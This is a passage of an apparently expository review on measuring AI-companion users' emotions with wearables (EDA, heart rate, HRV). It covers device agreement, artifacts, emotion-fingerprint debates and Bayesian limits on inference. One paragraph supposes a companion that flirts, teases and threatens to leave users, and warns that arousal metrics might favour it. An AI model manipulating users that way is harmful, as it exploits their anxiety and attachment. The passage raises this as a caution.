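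Brandebusemeyer and colleagues had 20 people wear three devices at once: a Shimmer3 GSR+ with sensors on the fingers, an Empatica E4 wristband and a Google Pixel Watch 2. Participants rested, did memory tasks, heard a sudden horn, practised slow breathing and jogged on the spot. A separate group of 18 wore the EmbracePlus, the successor to the E4, for some of the same tasks. After removing data affected by movement, the researchers discarded a further 3.9 percent of the Shimmer3 pulse data, 7.8 percent of the EmbracePlus data and 14.1 percent of the E4 data because the resulting heart rates were impossible. They discarded none of the Pixel Watch's heart rates for this reason, but the watch had already processed them, so its sensor was not necessarily better.

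All the devices picked up large changes, such as the one between resting and jogging, but they were less sensitive to small differences in memory-task difficulty. A chat is likely to produce changes closer in size to those between the memory tasks.

### Finger and wrist electrodes

Researchers usually record EDA from the palm or fingers. At the wrist, conductance tends to be lower and may be influenced more by sweating that cools the body. But finger electrodes interfere with typing, and participants in the study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found wristbands more comfortable. For evaluations outside a laboratory, a wristband may be the only practical choice.

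Wrist EDA can be hard to record during conversation. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite a study by Milstein and Gordon in which 30 people wore the E4 wristband alongside an established laboratory device while resting and while talking to someone. The wristband's heartbeat intervals agreed moderately to well with the laboratory device's, particularly at rest, but its EDA data were unreliable. Hand movements during conversation may have been partly responsible. People also move their hands when typing to an AI companion, though in a different way.

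Peeters and colleagues tested the EmbracePlus against a Shimmer3 with electrodes on the same wrist. Participants did breathing exercises and a Stroop task, in which they had to name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word's meaning. They then walked along a virtual plank 80 storeys above a city. The table shows how closely the two devices agreed for the 41 people with usable recordings from both.

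| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean conductance | 2.44 µS with the Shimmer3, 0.61 µS with the EmbracePlus |
| Mean correlation between the two signals | 0.30 overall, 0.35 for the part spent seated |
| Conductance level within 1.6 µS of each other | 18 of 41 people |
| Total response amplitude within 0.6 µS per minute | 10 of 41 people |
| Number of responses within 2.5 per minute | 2 of 41 people |

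For seven people the two signals were negatively correlated, so one tended to rise as the other fell. This is poor agreement for two devices about a centimetre apart. The Shimmer3 used gel electrodes and the EmbracePlus used dry metal ones, which may explain part of the difference. The study cannot show which reading was more accurate, or how well either would match a recording from the fingers.

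The EmbracePlus still registered strong stress. During the virtual plank task, which participants rated the most stressful, all four EDA measures rose on both devices. During the milder Stroop task, all four rose on the Shimmer3. On the EmbracePlus, conductance level and the average of the fast-changing part of the signal rose, but the number and total amplitude of responses did not. Many real responses on the EmbracePlus may have been smaller than the 0.01 µS threshold, because its median conductance was only 0.21 µS.

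An evaluator who uses this wristband should therefore prefer the two averages to counts of responses, and should not treat an unchanged count as evidence that a chat had no effect. Comparing microsiemens across studies that used different devices is also unreliable. In a study that Peeters and colleagues cite, even the older E4 gave higher values than the EmbracePlus when people wore both at once.

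### Movement and missing data

When a hand moves, an electrode can slide or press harder on the skin, and the resulting jump in conductance can look like a skin conductance response. Peeters and colleagues looked for sudden jumps that reversed within 1.5 seconds, which is too fast for a typical response. They replaced these sections with a straight line between the good data on either side. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues instead used the motion sensors in the research devices to remove data whenever movement exceeded the person's average by more than one standard deviation. They filled the gaps with a smooth curve.

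Both methods have drawbacks. A threshold based on each person's movement removes some data even from someone who sits almost still, and allows more movement in someone restless. The filled sections look like data but contain no measurements, so evaluators should report how much of each recording they filled. Removing sections with movement can also bias the results. If users fidget or wipe their eyes when a conversation upsets them, this will remove some of the most emotional moments.

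Some recordings are too poor to repair. Peeters and colleagues excluded 12 of their 53 participants, five because of the EmbracePlus signal and seven because of the Shimmer3 signal. Laboratory studies with finger electrodes also lose data. *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* reports losing the skin conductance data of 10 of 44 participants to technical problems and rejecting 14.8 percent of the trials from the rest. At the rate of loss in Peeters and colleagues' study, an evaluator would need to recruit about 52 people to get 40 usable recordings.

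### Baseline correction

People differ greatly in their usual heart rate and skin conductance, so researchers measure change from a baseline, a person's resting or usual level. Kastendieck and colleagues showed participants a relaxing three-minute video of a beach and subtracted the mean conductance level during the video from later values. If one user's conductance goes from 2 to 3 µS and another's from 8 to 9 µS, both values rise by 1 µS.

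These two changes may not be equally large, since the first is an increase of 50 percent and the second of 12.5 percent. Some researchers therefore divide each response by the person's largest response in the session, as in the study of learned fear. This makes people easier to compare, but one false spike can make all of that person's other scores too small.

The timing of the baseline matters too. A user who has just arrived at a laboratory may be nervous, and a high baseline would make the later chat look calming. Dry electrodes also need time to make good contact with the skin, and Peeters and colleagues allowed 15 minutes. Even with a careful procedure, people whose baseline happens to be unusually high will tend to show a fall afterwards, because extreme values are usually followed by more ordinary ones. Comparing the chat with a control activity, such as reading neutral text for the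 same length of time, helps separate these effects from the companion's.

### Reliability across sessions

An evaluator following individual users also needs to know whether each person's values are consistent between sessions. Jang and colleagues tested 12 students once a week for ten weeks. Each week, the students watched six new film clips chosen to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and they looked at a blue screen for a minute before each clip. The researchers compared recordings from the last 30 seconds of the blue screen with those from the 30 seconds of film that the student had found most intense.

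Cronbach's alpha measures consistency and is close to 1 when the same people have high or low values in every session. For the frightening films, alpha was 0.91 for skin conductance level and 0.94 for heart rate. For the students' resting values, recorded while a blue screen was shown before the films, alpha was only 0.34 and 0.50. Any measure of change subtracts the resting value from the value during the film, so it includes the inconsistency of the resting values.

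The high alpha values also overstate the reliability of a single session, because alpha describes the average of all ten. Jang and colleagues report almost the same values for a single session, but their formula for it gives about 0.50 when alpha is 0.91. All of these figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 students.

Measures from longer recordings appear to be more stable. Quigley and colleagues report that heart period and HRV from 24-hour ECG recordings are highly consistent from one day to the next and fairly stable over months or years.

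A measure that is unreliable for individuals can still give a clear result for a group. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) discuss this "reliability paradox" in *Beyond classical metrics*. Suppose a harsh message raises nearly everyone's skin conductance by about 0.1 µS. The average effect will be easy to detect, but the small differences between users will be mostly noise. An evaluator could then conclude that harsh messages cause a bodily response, but could not tell which users were most sensitive to them.

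### What consumer watches and rings provide

Consumer devices are cheaper than research devices, and many users already own one. The usefulness of the data depends largely on how much the manufacturer has processed them before anyone else can see them.

| What the device provides | What an evaluator can calculate | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ECG or optical signal | Heart rate and RMSSD, after checking each beat | Little |
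| Time between beats | Heart rate and RMSSD | Whether the device missed or invented beats |
| Heart rate every few seconds | Average heart rate | Variation from beat to beat |
| Stress score | Neither heart rate nor RMSSD | The measurements and the formula |

RMSSD cannot be calculated from an average heart rate. Four identical intervals of 805 ms give the same 74.5 beats per minute as the earlier example, but their RMSSD is zero.

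*Consumer Wearables and Affective Computing for Wellbeing Support* (2020) reported that the Apple Watch 5 gave researchers a heart rate every five seconds and no other physiological signal. A comparison of devices in *Wearable Healthcare Devices for Monitoring Stress and Attention Level in Workplace Environments* (2024) listed raw data access for the E4 and EmbracePlus but not for the Apple Watch Series 4. These are older watches, and a new model or software update can change access.

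A wearable can have a sensor whose data evaluators cannot use. The Pixel Watch 2 measures both the optical pulse and EDA, but when Brandebusemeyer and colleagues wrote their own app to extract the data, they could not interpret most of the pulse and EDA values because Google and Fitbit do not disclose the format. They could use only heart rate, skin temperature and movement, and could not calculate HRV. With smart rings that measure the pulse at the finger, it also matters whether the company provides the optical signal, the time between beats or only a summary.

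Many devices, such as Garmin watches, also display a "stress score". The manufacturer calculates it on a simple scale from one or more sensor readings, often including HRV. The formula is usually secret, so an evaluator cannot tell whether a score rose because heart rate increased, because HRV fell or because the software handled a movement differently. A software update could also change a user's scores even if their physiology has not changed.

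A stress score is therefore the company's interpretation of bodily signals, rather than heart rate or EDA itself. The word "stress" can make it look like a measurement of how the user feels. If a watch provides both a stress score and the time between heartbeats, an evaluator should use the time between heartbeats.

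## Can the signals tell pleasant from unpleasant feelings?

Skin conductance is unlikely to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings because only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system controls the sweat glands. Sympathetic activity can be strong or weak, but neither level obviously corresponds to pleasure or displeasure. Heart rate is a better candidate because the sympathetic branch raises it and the parasympathetic branch lowers it, so it could in principle rise for pleasant events and fall for unpleasant ones. Psychologists have tested this mostly by showing people pictures.

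### Experiments with pictures

Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984), in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, showed male students at Columbia University 25 slides, five each of sexual photographs of women, landscapes, people at leisure, unusual images such as cubist paintings, and medical photographs of burned or mutilated people. Each slide stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. After ten seconds, a light signaled the student to rate the slide's pleasantness from 1 to 7 and then talk about how it made him feel.

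The table shows averages for the 20 men included in the analysis (19 for skin conductance). The skin conductance responses are those that peaked within five seconds of the slide appearing, and the change in heart rate was measured four seconds after it appeared.

| Slides | Rated pleasantness | Skin conductance response | Change in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned or mutilated people | 1.43 | 0.98 µS | −0.82 |
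| Unusual images | 4.35 | 0.62 µS | +1.72 |
| People at leisure | 4.70 | 0.49 µS | +1.35 |
| Landscapes | 5.84 | 0.37 µS | +1.25 |
| Sexual photographs | 5.83 | 1.16 µS | +4.10 |

Skin conductance rose sharply for both the sexual and the gruesome slides, so an observer who saw only a response of about 1 µS could not have told which kind the man was looking at. Heart rate differed between the two kinds by almost five beats per minute.

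The researchers also sorted the slides by each man's own ratings and found that skin conductance responses were largest at both extremes of pleasantness, while heart rate rose steadily from the least to the most pleasant slides. The test of the straight-line trend in heart rate gave F = 8.30 for 20 men, so the average trend was √(8.30 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.64 times the standard deviation of the individual trends. If those trends were normally distributed, we can roughly estimate that heart rate rose with pleasantness in about 74 percent of the men and fell in the rest. The U-shaped trend in skin conductance was about as consistent, at 0.67 standard deviations.

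Winton and colleagues suggested that heart rate and skin conductance together might indicate both how intense a feeling is and how pleasant it is. A large skin conductance response would indicate a very pleasant feeling if heart rate rose and a very unpleasant one if it fell. This is the best argument an evaluator of AI companions would have for inferring pleasantness from these signals.

But the table also gives reason to doubt that heart rate depends on valence alone. The men rated the landscapes and the sexual photographs as equally pleasant, yet their heart rate rose by 1.25 beats per minute for the landscapes and 4.10 for the sexual photographs. The gap may be chance, since heart rate for the sexual photographs did not differ significantly from heart rate for the three middle categories combined. It may also mean that excitement had its own effect.

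People most often cite a later experiment, *Looking at pictures* (Lang and colleagues, 1993), as evidence that the two signals track different aspects of emotion. Participants viewed each picture for six seconds and rated its valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin. When the researchers ranked each person's 21 pictures from least to most arousing, skin conductance responses rose with rank, with a correlation of 0.81. In an analysis of all the measures together, skin conductance grouped with ratings of arousal and interest and with the time people chose to spend on a picture, while heart rate grouped with ratings of pleasantness and with facial muscle activity.

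The correlation of 0.81 between skin conductance and arousal is for the group as a whole. Among individuals, 77 percent had a positive correlation, but only 33 percent had one above 0.37, the level needed for statistical significance. Averaging over many people removes much of the noise in each recording, so a group can show a strong correlation that is weak or absent in most of its members.

Skin conductance also varied somewhat with valence. It tended to be higher for unpleasant pictures (a correlation of −0.52 with pleasantness), even though ratings of valence and arousal were almost uncorrelated. Kosonogov, De Zorzi and colleagues (2017), in *Facial thermal variations*, tested this more directly by choosing pleasant and unpleasant pictures with similar published arousal ratings. They showed 24 students sets of ten pictures, for 40 seconds a set. Pleasant and unpleasant pictures both produced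 more and larger skin conductance responses than neutral ones, and they found no difference between the two. They could have missed a small difference with so few participants, but one that small would be of little use for judging a single conversation.

Results for heart rate are less consistent. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* (2023), Cuve, Harper and colleagues again found that the heart slowed more for pictures that people rated more negatively. In *Emotion and motivation I* (2001), however, it slowed most for threats, violent death and erotica, whereas in the Columbia experiment erotic pictures produced the largest increase in heart rate.

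The task may be part of the explanation. The Columbia students knew they would soon have to rate each slide and talk about it, and preparing to respond speeds up the heart. Winton and colleagues argued that this preparation probably raised heart rate by the same amount for every slide. If so, it would explain why heart rate mostly rose in their experiment, but not why erotica and violent death produced similar heart rate responses in the other.

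### Films and longer sequences

A film lasts longer than a slide and develops over time, so it is somewhat closer to a conversation. In *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, participants watched negative, neutral, sporting and erotic clips. Skin conductance followed the arousal of the clips regardless of valence. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.53. (This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variance that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside.)

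Heart rate was significantly related to valence (partial eta squared = 0.32), but the relation depended on the sports clips. The heart slowed during all four kinds of film, and it slowed least during sports. Heart rate did not distinguish the negative clips from the neutral or erotic ones. An evaluator who read only that heart rate "was related to valence" would overestimate how well it tells pleasant from unpleasant feelings.

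Sato and Kochiyama (2022), in *Exploration of Emotion Dynamics Sensing Using Trapezius EMG and Fingertip Temperature*, had 30 volunteers watch five clips of about three minutes each. The volunteers then watched the clips again and used a mouse to rate how they had felt from moment to moment. Skin conductance rose and fell with their ratings of arousal. The muscle that lowers the brow was more active during unpleasant moments, and the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth was more active during pleasant ones. Facial muscle activity is therefore a more promising measure of valence than skin conductance, but measuring it this way requires electrodes on the face, which few people would wear while confiding in an AI companion.

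*Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* (Brouwer, van Wouwe and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the effects last by presenting 11 people with two-minute blocks of pictures, sounds or both. The items within each block had similar valence and arousal. Over the first minute, heart rate was higher in pleasant blocks than in unpleasant ones, as in the Columbia experiment, but it was also lower in high-arousal blocks than in low-arousal ones. A low heart rate could therefore mean that a block was unpleasant, highly arousing, or both.

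The heart rate differences tended to shrink in the second minute, although the change was statistically clear only for arousal. The difference in skin conductance between high-arousal and low-arousal blocks grew instead. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that sweat takes time to build up and that the sweat glands have no parasympathetic "brake" like the heart's. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but if the pattern holds, heart rate becomes a weaker indicator of valence as an experience goes on. That would limit its use in a typical chat, which lasts much longer than two minutes.

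Heart rate variability has not reliably distinguished pleasant from unpleasant feelings either. In the same experiment, RMSSD was higher in high-arousal blocks and unrelated to valence. In *Modulation of individual and synchronized activities of ankle plantarflexors during quiet standing*, an experiment on people standing still, RMSSD was higher for unpleasant material than for pleasant, while average heart rate showed no overall effect of valence. Skin conductance again rose only with arousal. Software that tries to recognise emotions from electrodermal activity also generally predicts arousal better than valence, according to a meta-analysis by D'Amelio and colleagues (2023).

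### Why a slowing heart may not carry over to a conversation

Earlier research had shown that the heart slows for a few seconds when a person pays attention to something new, and Brouwer and colleagues think this explains why it slowed when people sat looking at exciting pictures. Unpleasant pictures may slow the heart partly because people find it hard to look away from them. Winton and colleagues doubted that attention fully explained the slowing, since people are also unlikely to ignore very pleasant pictures. But they describe a 1973 experiment by Libby, Lacey and Lacey in which the heart slowed more when a picture was more unpleasant and when it held people's attention more. A slower pulse while someone reads a companion's message could therefore mean that the message was hurtful or merely that it was interesting.

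The Columbia students' heart rate began to climb when they started to speak and was still climbing 13 seconds after the slide appeared, which Winton and colleagues attributed to the speaking itself. Because users must also reply to a voice companion, such increases would occur throughout the conversation, whatever the users felt.

Much of what people discuss with a companion is remembered or imagined, and memories affect the heart differently from pictures. In studies that Brouwer and colleagues review, recalling an emotional event generally sped up the heart, whether the memory was pleasant or unpleasant. If a user's pulse rises while they talk about a breakup, the memory results therefore indicate only that they are remembering something emotional. An evaluator who applied the rule from the picture experiments, that a faster heart means a more pleasant feeling, could record a painful conversation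 as a happy one.

Timing is another difficulty. At Columbia, the heart slowed about one second after a slide appeared, sped up to a peak at about four seconds and slowed again at about nine. Only the change at four seconds differed with pleasantness. Averaging over a longer period can hide that change completely. For example, if heart rate is 4 beats per minute above its starting level for three seconds and 2 below for six, the average change over the nine seconds is (4 × 3 − 2 × 6) ÷ 9 = 0. Winton and colleagues think such averaging is why earlier experiments, which averaged heart rate over ten seconds or ten beats, found no response to similar slides.

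Evaluators of AI companions usually have to average over longer periods than that, because chats rarely contain clearly timed events. Sending single, short messages at known times might recover the brief response, but it would reveal little about how a user feels during an ordinary chat.

Brouwer and colleagues warn against generalising from passive viewing to situations in which people act. The opposite assumption, that a faster heart means distress, is also unsafe, because heart rate can rise when a user is laughing as well as when they are frightened or angry.

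### Do particular emotions have their own bodily patterns?

Even if no single signal shows whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, several together might identify the emotion. If fear, anger and joy each had a distinctive pattern of heart rate, sweating, breathing and blood pressure, an evaluator could recognise the emotion and infer whether the user felt good or bad.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of this idea among recent reviews. It combined 202 studies in which researchers provoked emotions in healthy adults in a laboratory, for example with films or imagined scenes, and measured changes in autonomic activity. Across the emotion categories, 59.4 percent of the autonomic variables showed an average increase, which means that emotional episodes often activate the body, on average. The figure is a percentage of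 variables, not of people who responded or emotions correctly identified.

The pattern of these increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance differences between samples would produce, was about 30 percent or more for 54 percent of the average effects. The method of provoking the emotion explained little of this variation. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, made the average effects even smaller.

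These results do not directly show whether the signals differ between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Siegel and colleagues tested emotion categories such as anger and sadness, and left valence and arousal for a separate report. Signals could fail to separate fear from anger, which are both unpleasant, and still separate both from joy. Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the two senior authors, writes in *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, that none of four meta-analyses found a consistent and specific bodily pattern for any emotion. Even if a similar analysis found an average difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings across many experiments, such a difference is much easier to detect than one that would show how one person felt during one conversation.

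### The dispute over variation

Paul Ekman and Robert Levenson, the best-known defenders of distinct bodily patterns for emotions, argue that emotions such as anger and fear evolved as responses to situations that recur in every human life. In their view, each emotion prepares the body for a different kind of problem, so each should have a characteristic pattern of autonomic activity. Siegel and colleagues call this the fingerprint hypothesis. As with real fingerprints, the pattern need not be identical each time, but it must be similar enough to recognise.

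Defenders of this view offer several explanations for why laboratory results vary. People may suppress or control what they feel, their nervous systems differ, and measurements contain errors. Levenson's main explanation is that laboratory emotions are too weak. A photograph of a snake does not frighten most people much, so it may not set off the full bodily response that a real snake would. If he is right, clear patterns should appear when the emotion is strong enough.

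This objection is reasonable, since ethics committees limit how frightened or angry researchers may make their volunteers. Different methods of provoking emotion produced similarly mixed results, which counts somewhat against the objection because some methods are presumably stronger than others, but all of them may be too weak. Siegel and colleagues complain that explaining every mixed result as weak emotion or error makes the fingerprint hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. A fair test would need recordings made during intense emotions in daily life, and good evidence of what people felt and were doing at the time.

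Sylvia Kreibig's *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010), a review of 134 publications, reached a more favourable conclusion than Siegel and colleagues did. It found considerable specificity in the body's responses to emotions when researchers distinguish subtypes of an emotion. For example, sadness with crying and sadness without crying may involve different bodily responses that cancel out when researchers average them together as "sadness".

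Barrett and Karen Quigley, who were both senior authors on the 2018 meta-analysis, interpret the variation differently in *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes* (Quigley and Barrett, 2014). They draw on a theory of how the mind constructs emotions, in which the body prepares for what a person is about to do. Someone who is angry may shout, cry, freeze or smile politely at a manager, and each of these requires something different from the heart and lungs. On this view, no single bodily pattern underlies all anger. "Anger" is a category that people use to group varied episodes, much as a biological species is a population of differing individuals. Variation is then part of what an emotion is, and better experiments would not remove it.

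Since Barrett and Quigley helped to write the meta-analysis that supports their theory, readers might wonder whether a team with other views would have reached the same conclusion. The mixed results are hard to attribute to the team's views, because the 202 experiments came from many laboratories, but those views could more easily have affected which of the two interpretations the team chose. Kreibig's subtypes and Barrett's populations also overlap. If every emotion divides into a few subtypes with stable patterns, Kreibig is right that bodily responses are specific to emotions, but if nearly every situation needs its own subtype, there is little support for the idea that each emotion has a distinctive bodily pattern.

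Neither side of the dispute offers a simple way to read valence from heart rate, so an evaluator does not have to settle it. Brouwer and colleagues report Kreibig's suggestion that the heart tends to slow in passive emotions, such as sadness without crying and contentment, and to speed up in active ones, such as joy and anger. Each pair includes a pleasant and an unpleasant feeling. *Children's Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia Reactivity During Sadness-Eliciting Tasks*, a newer meta-analysis by Saija, Pallini and colleagues, likewise describes sadness as an exception among negative emotions because the heart slows. Even if Kreibig is right, a user whose pulse falls during a chat could be either content or sad.

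Levenson's reply does not help with most conversations either. If a film in a laboratory is too weak to produce a recognisable pattern, an ordinary chat about the day is probably too weak as well. A user in a crisis might be an exception, but the distress would usually show sooner and more clearly in the user's words than in data from a wristband.

### Warmth and comfort

Research on emotion and the body has concentrated on fear, anger and other unpleasant states, but AI companions mostly aim at pleasant ones. *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions* (Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues, 2022) combined 180 studies with 6,546 participants and covered 11 emotions, including lively ones such as excitement, joy and amusement and quieter ones such as contentment, gratitude and attachment love. These emotions produced either no increase in autonomic activity or weak increases that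 varied greatly between studies. The paper presents its conclusions as hypotheses for further testing because the existing studies have limitations.

Designers of AI companions hope to evoke several of these emotions. A user who feels cared for may experience something like attachment love, gratitude or contentment. If such feelings barely change heart rate or skin conductance, an evaluator should expect a flat recording from both a successful conversation and a boring one. An evaluator who treated a strong bodily response as a sign of emotional engagement would then score a companion that startled or provoked people above one that made them feel quietly content.

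The same bias could affect comparisons between companions. Suppose one version of a companion listens patiently and another flirts, teases and sometimes threatens to leave. Skin conductance would probably be higher with the second version, but the recordings could not show whether its users were delighted or anxious. A company that relied on the recordings to choose a version might select the one that upset people more.

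Comfort might instead appear as a fall in heart rate and skin conductance from a high level, as when a companion calms a distressed user. According to the "undoing" hypothesis in psychology, positive emotions help the body recover from the sympathetic activation that stress and negative emotions cause. If this is correct, both signals should fall sooner when a companion makes a distressed user feel better than when the user does a neutral activity.

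Behnke, Pietruch and colleagues (2022), in *The Undoing Effect of Positive Emotions*, tested the hypothesis by combining 16 studies with 1,220 participants. In most cases, people recovered no faster with positive emotions than in neutral conditions. The analysis concerned recovery of the body, so a person can still feel comforted without their body calming down any sooner.

The comparison with neutral conditions is essential because the body recovers from most upsets without help. Even a faster fall than in a control group would not show whether the user's feelings were pleasant. The user may have felt relieved, but a user who had grown tired of the conversation or given up hope of being understood could calm down in the same way.

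## What can be inferred from one user's rise in heart rate or skin conductance?

A rise in heart rate or skin conductance might show that something in the conversation caused an emotional response in the user, but it cannot show whether the user felt good or bad. Group experiments give some support to inferring emotion from such a rise, since emotional episodes often activate the body on average. For a single user, the inference fails whenever something other than emotion could have caused the rise, and an ordinary chat contains many such causes.

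### What else changes the signals during a chat

After a voice companion finishes a long reply, the user may sigh, sit up and start to answer. The sigh, the movement and the speech can each change heart rate or skin conductance, even if the reply had no emotional effect on the user. The table gives the usual direction of these changes.

| Cause | Skin conductance | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | More frequent responses | Rises |
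| A deep breath or sigh | Often a brief response | Rises as the person breathes in, then falls |
| Typing | False jumps if the electrodes move | May rise slightly |
| Standing up | May rise | Rises by roughly 10 to 20 beats per minute |
| Mental effort | Rises | Usually rises |
| Surprise | A brief response | Slows briefly for something new, speeds up for a startling noise |
| A warm room | Rises over minutes | May rise slightly |
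| Caffeine | Level tends to rise | Varies with the dose and the person's habits |
| Beta-blockers | Little direct effect | Falls, and rises less under stress |
| Drugs that block acetylcholine | Responses shrink or disappear | May rise |

Some of these effects are larger than those of emotion. In the experiment by Winton and colleagues, heart rate differed by about five beats per minute between sexual and gruesome photographs, less than the usual effect of standing up. Skin conductance also responds to exertion. *Electrodermal Activity as a Unimodal Signal for Aerobic Exercise Detection* (2026) describes software that could tell rest from aerobic exercise using skin conductance alone, in people whose recordings were not in its training data. A user who chats while walking home may therefore look emotionally aroused.

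Medication can affect heart rate and skin conductance differently. Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and sometimes for anxiety, weaken the effect of norepinephrine on the heart. They have little direct effect on the sweat glands, which respond to acetylcholine. Some older antidepressants and antihistamines block acetylcholine, so a user who takes one could cry through a conversation and produce an almost flat skin conductance recording. Comparing users with their own baselines removes a drug's steady effect on heart rate, but it cannot restore responses that the drug has suppressed.

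Conversation itself changes skin conductance, and the change depends on what the person is doing. In *Physiological responses to proposals during dyadic decision-making conversations*, Stevanovic, Tuhkanen and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance on one foot while 30 pairs of women were asked to agree on adjectives for Donald Duck and for the president of Finland. The women averaged 2.76 skin conductance responses per minute over the whole task and 4.03 per minute in the five seconds around the end of each proposal. Among those without depression, the rate was 4.60 per minute for the woman making a proposal and 2.91 for the woman hearing it.

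Stevanovic and colleagues suggest that making a proposal is arousing because it exposes the speaker to judgement. That may be right, but the proposer had also just thought up an adjective and spoken, while her partner had been listening, so mental effort and speech could explain part of the difference. Likewise, a user who asks questions and makes suggestions may have more responses than one who mostly listens to the companion, even if both feel the same.

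### From a state to a signal, and back again

*Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (Cacioppo and Tassinary, 1990) describes a logical problem with inferring a person's psychological state from a physiological signal. Experiments usually show that a state produces a signal. For example, researchers frighten people and find that their skin conductance rises. This result does not justify an evaluator in inferring fear from raised skin conductance, just as the fact that influenza usually causes a fever does not show that a person with a fever has influenza.

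The experiment estimates P(signal | state), the probability of the signal when the person is in the state. The evaluator needs P(state | signal), the probability that the person is in the state when the signal is present. These probabilities can be very different if other states also produce the signal.

Cacioppo and Tassinary classify relations between a state and a signal by how many states produce the signal and how widely the relation holds.

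| | Holds in certain settings | Holds in every setting |
|---|---|---|
| Several states produce the signal | Outcome | Concomitant |
| Only one state produces the signal | Marker | Invariant |

An invariant would be ideal, but a marker would be enough if the evaluation kept to the setting where the marker works. In an experiment where people sit still and a light warns them of an electric shock, a skin conductance response just after the light is fairly good evidence that they expect the shock, because the researchers have removed most other causes. In a chat, the same response is only an outcome. The message may have upset the user, but the user might also have sighed or been trying to work out what the message meant.

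The study of proposals by Stevanovic and colleagues shows how easily an emotional explanation can fit a signal. The researchers began with two opposite predictions. Acceptance might calm the proposer, as sympathetic listening calms someone telling a story, or reaching a joint decision might be arousing. Skin conductance responses were more frequent after acceptance (5.61 per minute, against 3.17 without it, among women without depression), and the researchers suggested that the proposer felt responsible for the decision. If the rate had fallen, they could have attributed the drop to relief. The pair also had to move on to the next letter of the alphabet after each decision, so preparing for a new task is another possible cause.

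### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a signal should change an evaluator's mind. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a given message moved the user before looking at the recording. Skin conductance responses follow 70 percent of messages that move the user and 40 percent of those that don't. The table shows the expected results for 100 messages.

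| | Response | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message moved the user | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Message did not | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

A response follows 49 messages, of which 21 moved the user. The probability that a message with a response was moving is therefore 21 ÷ 49, or about 43 percent. Written as a formula:

P(moved | response) = (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.21 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.43

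Given the response, the probability that the message moved the user rises from 30 to 43 percent. The message still probably did not move the user, even though most moving messages produce a response.

If the evaluator controls for other causes, for instance by keeping the user seated and silent, responses might follow only 10 percent of the other messages. There would then be 7 responses to those messages instead of 28, and the probability would become 21 ÷ (21 + 7) = 75 percent. This improvement would come entirely from removing other causes, since the user's body would be no more sensitive to emotion than before.

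The result also depends on how often messages move the user. If only 5 percent do, which may be more realistic for a chat about dinner, a response raises the probability that a message moved the user to about 8 percent without controls and 27 percent with them. An evaluator who searches a long recording for peaks will mostly find peaks unrelated to emotion.

The absence of a response is weak evidence too. In the table, 9 of the 51 messages without a response were moving, so the probability that a message was moving falls only from 30 to about 18 percent. Some states may leave no clear trace. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Really Empathic?*, recorded listeners in 34 pairings while another person described an emotional experience. Listeners who reported more empathy at that moment had skin conductance and heart rates that overlapped substantially with those of listeners who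 reported less. The study had only 18 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

More data do not necessarily solve the problem. A single response is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the user was moved as if the user was not. Suppose an evaluator starts again with a 30 percent probability that a whole conversation moved the user, then sees a response after each of five messages. Together, the responses would multiply the odds by 1.75⁵, or about 16.4, and raise the probability to 88 percent. But this calculation assumes that other causes of a response occur independently for each message. If the user was pacing the room throughout, all five responses may have the same cause, and together they are little better evidence than one. Agreement between heart rate and skin conductance has the same limitation, because speaking and standing up can raise both.

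To do this calculation with real numbers, an evaluator must know how often responses follow messages that moved users and how often they follow other messages. This requires knowing which messages moved users, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

### Are the signals trustworthy because people cannot fake them?

Researchers often recommend bodily signals as hard to fake. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes skin conductance and the optical pulse signal as a "direct, involuntary window into emotional states" and as harder to control consciously than the face or voice. *Human Affects Classification During Human-Robot Interaction* (Almohammed, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that physiological signals "cannot be simulated or manipulated by humans".

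Heart rate and skin conductance offer some protection against deliberately kind or guarded answers, because a loyal user can choose to give a kind rating but cannot directly control their sweat glands.

However, an involuntary signal can still have many causes. People shiver involuntarily from cold as well as fear. Similarly, users cannot stop their hearts from speeding up when they stand. This lack of control makes the signals hard to fake, but it also means that users cannot keep irrelevant changes out of them.

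People can also change the signals indirectly. Taking a deep breath, tensing the muscles or doing mental arithmetic can produce a skin conductance response, and slow breathing changes heart rate variability. People use similar methods against lie detectors, which record sweating and heart activity. Most users of an AI companion have no reason to do this deliberately, but they may do it unintentionally. For example, if a companion leads a user through a slow breathing exercise, the breathing may raise heart rate variability even if the user feels no better.

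The evidence for the claim that these signals are more truthful than self-report also tends to rest on self-report. Almohammed and colleagues report that their neural network classified people's emotional states with 89.04 percent accuracy. The correct answers used to score it came from questionnaires that people completed before and after interacting with a robot. Such a score measures agreement with self-report, so it cannot show that the signals are more truthful.

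### How emotion classifiers work

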